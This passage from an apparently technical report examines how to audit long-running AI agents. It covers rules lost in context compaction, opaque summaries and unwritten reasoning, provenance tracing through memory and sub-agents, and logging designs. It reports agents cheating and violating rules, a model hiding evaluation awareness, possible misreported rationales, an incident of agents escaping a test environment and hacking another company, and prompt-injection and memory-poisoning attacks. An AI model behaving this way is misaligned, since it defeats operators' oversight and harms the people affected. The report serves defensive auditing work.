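A small part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as a constraint. More than a third of the 269 were feature requirements, which describe what to build. Summaries lost only 6.2% of these, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues studied only rules that could be removed without changing the goal of the task, which excludes most feature requirements. Without the feature requirements, the 81% falls to about 74%.

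Wang and colleagues probably made their test harder by using artificial conversations. They joined about 128 separate conversations on average to reach 100,000 tokens of chat, and the inserted rule often had nothing to do with what followed. But they also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them, so natural constraints alone don't bring retention close to 81%.

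The choice of model seems to matter most. Wang and colleagues mainly tested smaller open-weight models, while the real sessions came from Claude Code. In the program-rebuilding tests, where every model had the same rules and summary instructions, Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. That gap is wider than the one between the two headline figures, although models that compact more often also have more chances to lose rules. An auditor would do better to measure the retention rate of the model and harness being audited than to rely on either headline figure.

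### Does losing a rule cause violations?

Chen (2026) reports a cleaner test in *Governance Decay*. Each of nine tasks gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then some ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule. Chen ran every task three times on each of seven models, and a program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden action.

No agent broke a rule with the full history in context, but after compaction agents broke them in 30% of runs, and the two worst models did so in 59%. Agents that never received the rule broke it in 47% of runs.

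Chen then checked whether the rule had survived compaction in 81 runs. By majority vote, three judges found that 18 summaries still contained the rule and 63 did not. No agent whose summary contained the rule broke it, while 40% of the others did. Chen also gave GLM-5.1, one of the seven models, a summary without the rule, and the model broke the rule in 60% of runs. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero.

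How often agents broke rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke rules in 7% to 13% of runs, whichever model was acting. With summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the range was 33% to 93%. So an auditor needs to know which model wrote the summary as well as which model took the action.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A model that still refuses obviously harmful requests after compaction may therefore have lost the operator's own rules.

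These rates won't carry over directly to ordinary use, because Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

A rule lost in compaction does not explain every later violation. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, when they still had the rules. The log therefore has to preserve the order of events, so that a reviewer can tell whether a violation began before or after the rule was lost.

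### Summaries and reasoning that the operator cannot read

All these studies relied on readable summaries. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that its guide describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer can store the item and send it back with the next request. An auditor could have the entire conversation before compaction and every output after it, and still not know what the model retained. If the inbox experiment had used encrypted items, an auditor could not have distinguished the 28 sessions in which the agent had lost the rule from the two in which it had ignored it.

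The encrypted item can also contain settings. If a developer gives the model a new tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction stores the tool's definition inside the item, and the model can keep using the tool. A log of later requests might then show the model calling a tool that none of those requests lists.

As a workaround, an auditor could send the item back to the model and ask which rules apply. OpenAI's guide has a similar example, in which a developer compacts a conversation about a trip to Kyoto and then asks the model which city the trip is to. But the auditor would get a new output, and the model might guess a rule that the item doesn't contain or omit one that it does.

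Anthropic's documentation from May describes a block that contains the summary, which a developer can save and read. In the November version, a developer who uses automatic compaction can put recent messages back word for word, but has to remove the model's reasoning text, which Anthropic calls thinking, or let the server drop it. The log may therefore contain reasoning that the model could no longer consult. With compaction on demand, recent messages can keep their thinking under certain conditions.

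With Google's Gemini models, other software may do the summarising. Early 2026 documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists provider-run compaction for OpenAI and Anthropic models but not for Google's. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* page describes a gateway, a program between an application and a model provider. For Gemini and several other providers, the gateway calls a separate model to write the summary and inserts it into the instructions. The operator can choose that model and should be able to read its summary, but the application's log may not show which model wrote it.

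Some reasoning never becomes text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. As more reasoning goes unwritten, even a complete record of what the model read and wrote will explain less about why it acted.

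### Could internal activity serve as a record?

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, which change as it processes each token. Activations contain information that may not appear in the output, but a person cannot read them directly.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to translate them. One copy turns an activation $a$ into a written description, and the other uses only that description to produce an estimate $\hat{a}$ of the original numbers:

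$$a \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{a}$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{a}$ close to $a$. This is difficult if the description leaves out everything important, so the text tends to become more informative. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

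However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, so the two copies could in principle settle on a private code. The two-histories problem also applies here, because a short description can fit many different activations. Other tools have their own errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading concepts from a model's inner layers, partly by discarding noisy data and filtering out spurious words. They present this work as preliminary. An auditor using such a readout would need to know which version of the tool produced it.

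Lindsey reports that, when monitoring deployed models, Anthropic already uses tools that turn the models' internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard, and a full account of how a model works has been hard to achieve. For now, the text can help an auditor decide where to look, but it is weak evidence of why a model acted as it did.

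Storing activations takes a lot of space. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, each token needs about 1.3 megabytes. A context of 150,000 tokens would need nearly 200 gigabytes, compared with less than one megabyte for the text. An operator could instead keep the model and the exact assembled context, then recompute the activations later with only small numerical differences. That makes an accurate record of compaction even more important, because the wrong context would produce the wrong activations.

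It also requires the model to be available. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated on site for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, but they could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined the model's internal activity.

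### Reducing the losses

The simplest remedy is to keep rules out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any rule into a separate list, and attach the list to the compacted context. Retention rose above 90% in all three kinds of conversation. On questions with two possible answers, the share of responses that followed the rule rose from about 54%, little better than chance, to 93–96%. Chen similarly reinserted the rules after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero.

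A separate list would also give the auditor a record of which rules the model had. But Wang and colleagues' version reads only user messages, and Chen found that rules from stored memories or tool results also disappear. In Chen's tests, violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions, which a harness typically does not compact. Operators can put rules there if they know them in advance. Rules that users add during a run still need a list, and someone has to update it when a user changes or withdraws one.

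Saving the full history outside the context prevents the log from losing information, but it may not help the model. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On a benchmark where agents reproduce research papers, this made little difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An auditor would still want the file because it shows what the agent could have looked up, and the later tool calls show whether the agent did.

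Chai and colleagues' system, KVMEM, stores old context as the numerical values the model has already computed for it, and brings relevant blocks back at each step. On a set of long coding tasks, the success rate was 48.4% with KVMEM and 43.8% with compaction alone. Because bringing blocks back changes the model's input from step to step, an auditor would also need a record of which blocks the system selected.

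*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, checking the summary before the agent depends on it. The agent continues from the full context while another process writes the summary. A judge model then compares the summary with the agent's next few steps and corrects it if it lacks something those steps relied on. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. About 90% of the compaction failures in the study were omissions. Most of the rest changed or invented something, as when an instruction to remove a function from one file became an instruction to remove it everywhere. If the operator saves the comparison, an auditor can see what the agent did with the full context just before the summary replaced it.

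Instead of rewriting the context, developers can hide old tool results, which often take up much of it. In Salle and colleagues' version, the harness keeps the name and arguments of each old tool call but replaces its output with a fixed notice. On the paper-reproduction benchmark, scores stayed close to those with ordinary summaries. User messages stay intact unless hiding results frees too little space, in which case the harness falls back on a summary. Hiding results can still mislead an auditor. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the company's server clears old results before the prompt reaches the model, so the developer's copy may contain results that the model didn't receive.

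*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) extends this approach to whole stretches of work. The agent labels each stretch as exploration or action and states which exploration an action relied on. When the context gets too long, a fixed procedure removes old material in a set order and leaves user messages intact. The agent completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens without a measurable loss of accuracy, though this was a single session.

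Because the procedure involves no model, an auditor with the full log, the agent's labels and the token limit could rerun it and reconstruct exactly what was in the model's context at any step. But the labels come from the agent. If it fails to mention that an edit depended on a particular file, the procedure may remove that file's contents too early, and the record will not show that dependency.

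## Can an action be traced back through memory, schedules and other agents?

Even a complete set of session logs may not show which entry in one log led to which entry in another. Those connections belong in a provenance record, which shows where a piece of information came from and how it has changed.

### Provenance as a graph

*PROV-DM* (2013), a general vocabulary for provenance from W3C, the web's main standards body, starts from three kinds of thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an email or a stored note. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

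Relations with past-tense names connect these things. If an assistant reads an email and writes a note about it, the writing *used* the email, the note *was generated by* the writing, and the note *was derived from* the email. The writing *was associated with* the assistant, which *acted on behalf of* its owner. Together these form a graph in which things are points and relations are arrows that lead back in time. An auditor traces an action by following the arrows from it to its sources.

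Derivation is the hardest relation to record. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Derivation therefore requires more than use and generation, and W3C leaves it to whoever makes the record to decide when it holds. The same difficulty arises when a model writes a note with forty items in its context. A log of the context shows that all forty were available, but not which ones shaped the note.

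*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it, so an auditor who finds the cause still has to check whether it justified the action. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in the survey tests the complete chain of provenance, so there is little evidence on how often a full trace succeeds.

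### One account number over 37 days

The invented payment assistant from the coverage example shows where tracing fails. On day 60 it paid £1,850 into an account ending in 4471 because of a note it had made from an email on day 23. Suppose that on day 41 a clean-up job had merged this note with an older one that gave a different account number, and kept only the newer number.

| Step | What the session log holds | Link it drops |
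|---|---|---|
| Day 23: the assistant reads the email | The email's text | From the email to whoever really sent it |
| Day 23: it writes a note | The note's text | From the note to the item in context that it came from |
| Day 41: the clean-up job merges two notes | Nothing, because the job runs outside any session | From the merged note to the two originals |
| Day 60: the harness retrieves the merged note | The note's text | From the text to a particular stored entry and version |
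| Day 60: the assistant pays | The payment request | From the account number to the note |

The last link is easy to guess because the same four digits appear in the note and the payment. But the memory that payments under £2,000 need no approval also influenced the payment, and it left no matching text. The merge is the most serious problem, because a fraud investigator would look for a sudden change of bank details, and the clean-up job removed the old number.

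A stored note may have no visible author. In Brady's system, a background process writes memories after each cycle. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries from real memory stores, which found that the system had created 96% of them silently and without the user's authorisation. For most memories, then, an auditor may find no request to remember something.

Stored items can also lose influence without any event that a log could record. Brady's system halves its confidence in a fact every 30 days by default, and it calculates the new value only when it reads the fact. A fact from day 23 would have 43% of its original confidence by day 60. An auditor can recompute that value, but only with the starting confidence, the dates and the half-life that applied.

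Even good record-keeping can leave few complete chains. If a system records each link with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of an unbroken chain of $k$ links is

$$P(\text{unbroken}) = p^k$$

Tracing the payment back to the email takes four links, from the payment to the retrieved text, then to the merged entry, the original note and the email. If each link independently has a 90% chance of being recorded, an auditor can follow the whole chain 66% of the time. At 75%, this falls to 32%. Real gaps aren't independent, because a merge job that records no sources breaks every chain that passes through it.

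### Walking back from an action to a web page

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness write a record at every state transfer, meaning any movement of information between the model's context, its run history, its memory and the outside world. Each record identifies every piece of content that went in or came out and includes its digest.

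In their worked example, an agent reads a web page that contains an instruction aimed at it. Content from the page enters persistent memory, and a later session retrieves it and takes a prohibited action. An auditor would walk back as follows:

1. The action record identifies the content behind the tool call, including a recalled memory, and the permission that the agent used.
2. The record of how the harness assembled the context gives the memory's digest and the decision to admit it.
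3. The memory-write record, made in the earlier session, identifies the writer and the content that the memory came from.
4. The observation record gives the source of that content and the tool call that fetched it.

The content identifiers connect the two sessions, so the auditor doesn't need to guess from dates or wording. Matching digests in the second and third records would also show that the memory hadn't changed in between. If a clean-up job had merged the memory with others, a consolidation record would list the originals and any entry the new one replaced. The last step works only if the operator keeps the source text for as long as the memory exists.

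The harness itself has to label content with its source, because content can contain false statements about its own origin. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study of replayed agent runs in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this.

In 120 test runs with deliberate faults, the full records identified the exact faulty step 98.3% of the time, compared with 48.3% without the content identifiers. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records, so performance on live systems could be much worse. The first step of the walk is also weak, because a harness can record what was in the context when the model acted, but not which items the model relied on.

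### What consolidation removes

A memory without a pointer to its source might still mention the source in its text, as in "according to an email, the supplier's account ends in 4471". Consolidation often removes that mention too. Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding that consolidation dropped the limits on a claim's use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

The finding comes from Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They added each of seven types of claim to 50 customer-service conversations, making 350 pairs. In one conversation in each pair, the user stated the claim directly. In the other, the claim came only from a source the user hadn't endorsed, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. The rest of the conversation and the later task were identical.

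Seven models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, five of which Zhan and colleagues adapted from existing memory systems. Another model judged whether each memory implied more authority than its source had. For example, if a third party reports that the user lives in Seattle, the memory "The user lives in Seattle" makes the report look like the user's own statement.

This happened at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, but that figure doesn't measure how often it happens. On average, the models stored 17.8% of the unendorsed claims with too much authority, stored 8.2% with their limits intact, and didn't store the other 74.0%. About 68% of the stored claims therefore lost their limits. The one exception among the 49 avoided this only because it stored none of the 350 unendorsed claims.

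Part of the loss comes from the instructions, since one of the seven sets told models to leave out provenance information. The tests also used adapted instructions rather than the memory products themselves. When Zhan and colleagues made models keep the claim, 55.8% of unendorsed claims gained authority. Adding an instruction to preserve the source and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%, which is still too high for an agent that makes payments.

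Losing the limits changed what agents did. Zhan and colleagues gave models a task that depended on a memory whose source had been removed. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where the original source didn't authorise it and 49.4% of cases where it did, so they could barely tell the two apart. An auditor with only the memory's text would have the same difficulty telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

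Mentioning the source in the text reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%, whereas a separate, correct authority label reduced them to 5.8%. In a test of one complete pipeline, labels that a model assigned automatically cut unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 to zero, with almost no change in the number of authorised tasks completed. But a label only specifies what an agent may do with a memory, so an auditor also needs a pointer to find the email from day 23.

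### Origins that nobody stored

If a system doesn't record where a memory came from, its origin is usually hard to reconstruct later. Ding and colleagues argue that an audit depends on information that the system should have saved when it wrote the memory and when it acted. Without this information, an auditor can inspect what a memory contains now, but not where it came from or which actions it led to. Of the 435 works in their survey, 88 dealt with audit and 269 with retrieval. These counts show what researchers work on, not how many deployed systems can support an audit.

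The survey also includes a small pilot of a test called AOEP-v0. Ding and colleagues fed memory systems a series of events, such as a restart, a deletion request, a withdrawn permission or an untrusted instruction, and then asked about the resulting state. The nine scenarios included 15 positive requirements, such as reporting the current permission or logging the reversal of an action.

| System | Requirements met |
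|---|---|
| Reference program that follows the test's own rules | 15 of 15 |
| Three systems that keep the full event text | 7 of 15 each |
| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts short facts from events | 4 of 15 |
| Mem0 itself, in a local set-up | 3 of 15 |
| No memory | 0 of 15 |

The three full-text systems scored the same despite retrieving text differently. They could usually report what someone had deleted, but they had no dedicated place to store the current version of a permission, the trust level of a source, conflicts between instructions or the reversal of actions. Extracting short facts made this worse because it turned the structured details of each event into plain text.

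The reference program's perfect score shows only that a system can pass the test. Ding and colleagues did not add the missing fields to the other systems and retest them, so the study doesn't show whether the fields alone would close the gap. The main comparison also used a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, to read the stored material. In a separate check of one full-text system, three other models of 3 to 8 billion parameters scored no higher. A much stronger model might infer more from the full event text, but it couldn't recover details that extraction had discarded.

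Ding and colleagues also read the public documentation of several deployed assistants. Users can often view, edit or delete memories, but the controls rarely show what a memory came from or which permissions applied when the assistant wrote it.

### Who set the schedule, and could they still authorise it?

On day 12, someone set the schedule that started the payment assistant on day 60. If that person was an office manager who left the firm on day 50, the log for day 60 would still contain an ordinary prompt to pay due invoices. To establish responsibility, an auditor needs to know who set the schedule, what permission they had, and whether that permission still applied when the schedule fired.

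Ding and colleagues point out that a scheduled action needs current authority, since something a user permitted last week may not be permitted today. The few benchmarks on triggers test whether an agent remembers to act, but not whether it can recognise a trigger whose authority has lapsed.

Brady's system records each piece of work as a tree, with a user's request or a scheduled event at the root and tool calls and other agents' work below it. An auditor can trace a tool call up to the scheduled event that started it, but may need an earlier tree to find out who set the schedule.

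*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an IETF draft that expired on 19 November 2026, proposes a record for every change in permission, whether a grant, approval, restriction, withdrawal or expiry. Each record gives the permission before and after the change, and who or what caused it. An auditor can put these records in order to work out which permission was in force at any moment. In the payment case, a grant on day 12 and a withdrawal on day 50 would show that the payment on day 60 had no valid authority.

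The draft's sample records show why the order of permission and action matters. In one run, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the user first gives permission to write to the calendar at 10:02. Kuehlewind and Birkholz wrote the samples only to illustrate the format, but an auditor who found this in a real log would have a clear violation to investigate. The draft reconstructs permissions within a run, but checking an action scheduled in one run and carried out in another would require permission records that span both.

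A valid permission can also cover more actions than the user intended. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that when an agent retries, delegates or restarts after a crash, it can act on one approval several times, with a new single-use token each time. Each token looks valid on its own, so the repetition can be detected only if the log includes an identifier for the original approval and a count of how often the agent has used it.

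### What passes to a sub-agent?

When an agent delegates work, it passes on a task, some data and some authority. Under W3C's definition of delegation, the delegating agent keeps some responsibility for the outcome, so an audit needs to cover that agent as well as the sub-agent that acted.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz's delegation record identifies who delegated to whom, what the sub-agent may do and when that permission ends. Later participants may not remove or reorder earlier ones in the chain. The sample record contains neither the task nor the data. Shah and Kathrotia's version adds both, along with the data's sources and the result the sub-agent returned.

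With the authority recorded, a program can check that a sub-agent received no more than the main agent had:

$$P_{\text{sub-agent}} \subseteq P_{\text{main agent}}$$

Here each $P$ is a set of permissions. It is also unclear whether the draft's samples follow this rule, because the main agent passes on permission to send email while every other sample shows only calendar permissions.

The data that agents exchange and read matters just as much. For example, the payment assistant might ask a sub-agent to confirm the supplier's bank details and pass along the note with the new account number. The sub-agent might then search the firm's memory, find the same note and reply "confirmed". In the main agent's log, this would look like independent evidence. Only a record of what the sub-agent received and read would show that its confirmation was based on the same note.

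### Did the item cause the action?

Even a complete chain of links can show that a memory was in the model's context without showing that it affected the action. Recording everything as a possible influence also makes the graph less useful. If each context holds 40 items, and each item came from another context of 40, an action has up to 1,600 possible sources after two steps. Trust labels spread in the same way. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted.

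An auditor can test for influence by removing an item and running the model again. If $x$ is the original context and $x_{-m}$ is the same context without memory $m$, the effect of the memory on action $a$ is

$$\Delta(m) = P(a \mid x) - P(a \mid x_{-m})$$

Model outputs vary, so a single pair of runs isn't enough. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) repeats the runs and reports a confidence interval for each effect. If the payment assistant used the wrong account in 20 out of 20 runs with the note and none out of 20 without it, the note clearly mattered. Even so, by the Wilson method that Shah uses, the true error rate without the note could be as high as about 16%.

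A test of a memory's effect should keep the rest of the context the same. *ConMem* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without one memory, and deliberately leaves out the earlier conversation to isolate the memory's effect. But an auditor wants to know what the memory did alongside the other seven inputs on day 60.

It also matters where the auditor removes the memory from. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, show that a stored memory affects an answer only if the system retrieves it. They express its overall usefulness for a query $q$ as

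$$U(m \mid q) = P(\text{retrieved} \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q)$$

where $U_R$ is the difference the memory makes once it is in the context. In their experiments, 52.2% of random changes to the memory store left the retrieved context exactly the same. Deleting a memory from the store and seeing no effect could therefore mean that it was useless, or only that the system never retrieved it. A log of what the system retrieved would settle which.

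When logs of the original retrieval results are missing, *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) suggests running the retrieval again, which is reliable only if the store and the search method haven't changed since. The paper's tool removes each retrieved memory in turn, replays the harmful event and measures how much the harm falls. It combines this score with a measure of how much each memory conflicts with similar ones.

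Tan and colleagues tested the tool on memory stores in which an attacker had planted about a fifth of the entries. With GPT-4o answering questions, the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Deleting the memories that the tool ranked highest reduced this to zero. Deleting the same number of the most frequently retrieved memories reduced it only to 67%, so how often a memory was retrieved was a poor guide to whether it caused the harm.

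Removing one memory at a time can mislead when an action has more than one cause. Suppose the wrong payment needed both the new account number and the rule that small payments require no approval. Removing either would prevent the payment, so each would appear fully responsible. If two memories contained the account number, removing only one of them would change nothing, so both would appear harmless.

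Shah's method handles this with Shapley values, which average an item's effect over every possible combination of the others. In both cases, each memory would receive half the responsibility. In a simulated failure that occurred only when two steps went wrong together, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero. Shah tested the method only on simulations with known causes. It doesn't cover real tools with side effects, so an auditor would have to rerun the payment with a simulated bank.

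Removing the note from day 60's context also tests only the final link. To test whether the email caused the note, the auditor would have to rerun day 23 without the email, and then rerun the merge on day 41. *DriftGuard* (2026) observes that tests of this kind run offline or after the event, so the record has to preserve what they need. It also has to help the auditor narrow the search, because testing every combination of the eight inputs on day 60, with 20 runs each, would take 5,120 runs for that session alone.

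## What should be recorded when no session closes the log?

The hypothetical payment assistant ran for 60 days before it paid £1,850 into a doubtful account, and the evidence was spread across an email, a stored note, a clean-up job and a schedule. No session ended, so there was no single complete record of these events. The operator of such a system needs another rule for when to write a log entry and what to put in it.

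There are four main designs. The operator can write an entry whenever something on a list happens, or keep every run in one append-only log. The operator can also follow Shah and Kathrotia and write a record at every state transfer, such as a memory write or a tool call. Or the operator can save snapshots (full copies of the system's state) at intervals, together with the changes between them. In the payment case, each design leaves a different gap:

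| Design | What an auditor would find | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Entries for listed events | The payment, and any error or alarm | The note and the merge, unless someone had listed them |
| One log across all runs | The email, the note and the payment, in order | The link from email to note, and the exact context on day 60 |
| A record at every state transfer | A chain from the payment back to the email | Anything that moved without passing through the harness |
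| Snapshots and changes | Both account numbers, and when the old one disappeared | Why it disappeared |

### Entries for listed events

ISO/IEC builds its draft logging standard around triggers, which are events that should produce a log entry. It sorts them into three groups:

- **Operation:** software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests, the outcomes of those requests, and the transmission of user information.
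- **Automated monitoring:** adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs from outside the system's intended domain, and model drift. This group also includes logging during model development for later audits.
- **Human oversight:** manual interventions and audits.

Operators can add to the list. ISO/IEC requires them to choose events according to risk and to explain their criteria in the system's technical documentation. Logging can also run continuously, on a schedule, or when a measurement crosses a threshold.

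This kind of log is short, and every entry is there for a reason. But the triggers mostly select events that look important when they happen. On day 23, the payment assistant read an ordinary email and made an ordinary note. On day 41, a clean-up job ran as designed. None of the listed triggers specifically covers writing a memory, merging memories or compacting a context. The firm could have added all three, but only if someone had foreseen that a line in a notes file would later redirect a payment.

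Recording a narrower list of events, such as errors alone, makes this worse. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, part of its guidance for agent developers, warns that an error-only log makes it harder to reconstruct the full sequence of events. The payment assistant's log might have been empty under this approach, because no software failed.

AWS recommends recording successful operations too, with fields for the time, trace, agent, session, type of operation, rationale and outcome. Most of these fields would help, but the rationale should be treated cautiously if it comes from the model. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In their design, the harness writes every record to a store the agent can't edit.

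When input is continuous, someone must also decide how often to write an entry. ISO/IEC suggests matching the frequency to the time resolution of the input, or raising it when the situation calls for it, such as during a cyberattack. But somebody has to notice the attack before the frequency can be raised, so the log will have less detail about what led up to that point than about what followed.

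### One log across all runs

With an append-only log, designers don't have to predict what will matter. Lin and colleagues built Scroll, a log that spans sessions and records every user message, model response, tool call and tool result. It stores small results in its database and large ones in separate files, keeping a short preview of each large result and a pointer to its file. Code that the model writes can read the log but not change it.

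Scroll also lets the agent keep the results of its calculations as named variables between model calls, and each variable carries metadata that identifies the events it came from. If the payment assistant had calculated a total from three invoices, an auditor could trace the total back to them.

The log does not directly record the model's input. When the context gets too long, Scroll first replaces old tool results with pointers and then, if necessary, removes whole stretches of the conversation. The log still holds all of this material, so an auditor can easily confuse what the agent could have looked up with what was actually in the model's context. An operator can fix this by recording each removal and each retrieval as an event with its own number.

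Every program that accesses the agent's state must also write to the same log. If the clean-up job on day 41 writes only to the memory database, the log will have no record that the old account number was removed, even if the harness logs everything else.

### Why spans struggle with work that never ends

Tracing tools suit a request that takes two seconds but fit a permanent process badly, so companies that already monitor their software with them may have trouble using them for an audit log. According to OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, a span holds an operation's name, its start and finish times, a pointer to its parent, a list of timestamped events, and links to causally related spans. The finish time is a problem because a permanent process doesn't have one.

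OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specifies the software that produces spans. The two built-in processors it defines pass a span on for export only once the span has finished. Suppose the firm gives the payment assistant one span for its whole life, starting on day 1, with a child span for every task. The tasks finish within minutes and their spans go to the firm's log store, but the parent stays in the running program's memory. An auditor on day 60 would find thousands of spans that point to a parent the store doesn't contain. If the program crashed on day 61, the parent and any data recorded on it would be lost.

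Newberg (2024), who co-founded a mobile app monitoring company, calls this restriction a blind spot because developers sometimes need to know that an operation has started before it completes. For an agent meant to run indefinitely, the blind spot would last for as long as the agent runs.

A long-lived span also fills up. By default, OpenTelemetry allows 128 events and 128 links per span, and the software may discard the rest. Brady's system produced about 1,265 log entries a day. If its harness had attached them all to one open span as events, the span would have reached the limit in under two and a half hours. The software should warn the operator when it discards something, but it may print that warning only once per span, even if the span stays open and loses entries for a year.

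Finished spans can also be lost. The standard batching processor holds up to 2,048 spans in a queue and drops new ones when the queue is full. A stalled export can run for up to 30 seconds before the software cancels it, and in that time a burst of more than about 70 spans a second could overflow the queue. Losing a few spans hardly matters when a company is measuring average response times, but in an audit log one of them could be the record of a payment. ISO/IEC calls for the technical documentation to specify how the system handles such failures, including overflow of the log's memory.

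The usual way around the first problem is to give each wake-up its own trace and link it to earlier ones, so that no span lasts for days. The monitoring company New Relic recommends links for long-running workflows whose steps exceed the normal limits on a trace's duration. A link needs the earlier span's identifier, so the harness has to save it where a later run will find it. The payment assistant could have stored the identifier with the note on day 23. On day 60, the harness could then have linked the payment's trace to the trace in which the assistant wrote the note.

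A developer can also write a custom processor. The specification gives processors access to each span from the moment it starts, and suggests using that access to report on all open spans at regular intervals. These reports would show that the assistant was running on day 41, even though its main span hadn't ended, but they would show what it was doing only if the developer included that too.

### What current tracing conventions cover

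The format for AI data is still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a guide from the software company TrueFoundry, explains that OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI into a separate repository in June 2026. Version 1.42.0 of the core conventions deprecates the old definitions because of the move. The new repository had the status "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. In late November, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the core project's list of AI attributes, still labelled all the current ones as moved. An operator who keeps logs for years should therefore store the version of the conventions with the data, because a field's name or meaning may change.

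The conventions include a field for grouping calls, the conversation identifier. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, developers of monitoring software should fill it in when it is readily available, for instance when the agent's framework manages the conversation history or the provider stores it. Developers who manage the history themselves may add the identifier. This works for a chat, but an agent that runs on a schedule may have no conversation, or a new one for each run. If each run starts a new conversation, the identifier would group the messages from day 60 but not connect them to those from day 23.

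A trace can also follow the conventions without containing any of the text. In the version from before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes the system instructions and input messages optional, and the operator has to switch them on. This protects private data, but an auditor might learn which model ran and how many tokens it read without learning what those tokens were.

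The core list names nine operations, including chat, retrieval, tool execution and running an agent, but none for compaction, consolidation or rollback. Developers may invent a name when no listed operation applies, though other companies' tools won't necessarily handle it. Wang reports that the new repository covers memory operations and planning. The conventions also include a field for the documents a search returned, with an identifier and a relevance score for each. If a harness filled this in for memory searches, an auditor could check whether the system had retrieved a particular note.

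Products follow the conventions only partly. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, tells its customers that Claude Code fills in the conversation identifier, the requested model and details of tool calls, but not agent names, standard span names or token usage in the conventional form. Customers can translate some of this with a processing step before the data reaches the log store. An auditor should check what that step does, because it changes the record after the agent produces it.

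### A record at every state transfer

Shah and Kathrotia identify eight kinds of state transfer, each with its own record:

| Transfer | What happens | What its record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Outside information enters the context | Source, digest, trust and sensitivity labels of each piece; the tool call that fetched it; for screens, a digest of the screenshot and the regions it contains |
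| Context assembly | The harness builds the model's input | Digests of rule files, tool definitions and recalled memories; the decision to admit each memory; which rules have a control that enforces them |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older context | Identifiers and user rules kept or dropped; a pointer to the full transcript and its digest |
| Memory write | The agent stores something for later | Source pieces, their digests and labels; the writer; an authority label; the result of any verification |
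| Consolidation | A process merges or rewrites memories | Source entries and digests; an authority label; whether the entry is still valid; entries it replaces or revokes |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | Tool and arguments; sources and labels of the inputs; the approval, the permission and how often the agent has used the approval; the time; any screen element clicked |
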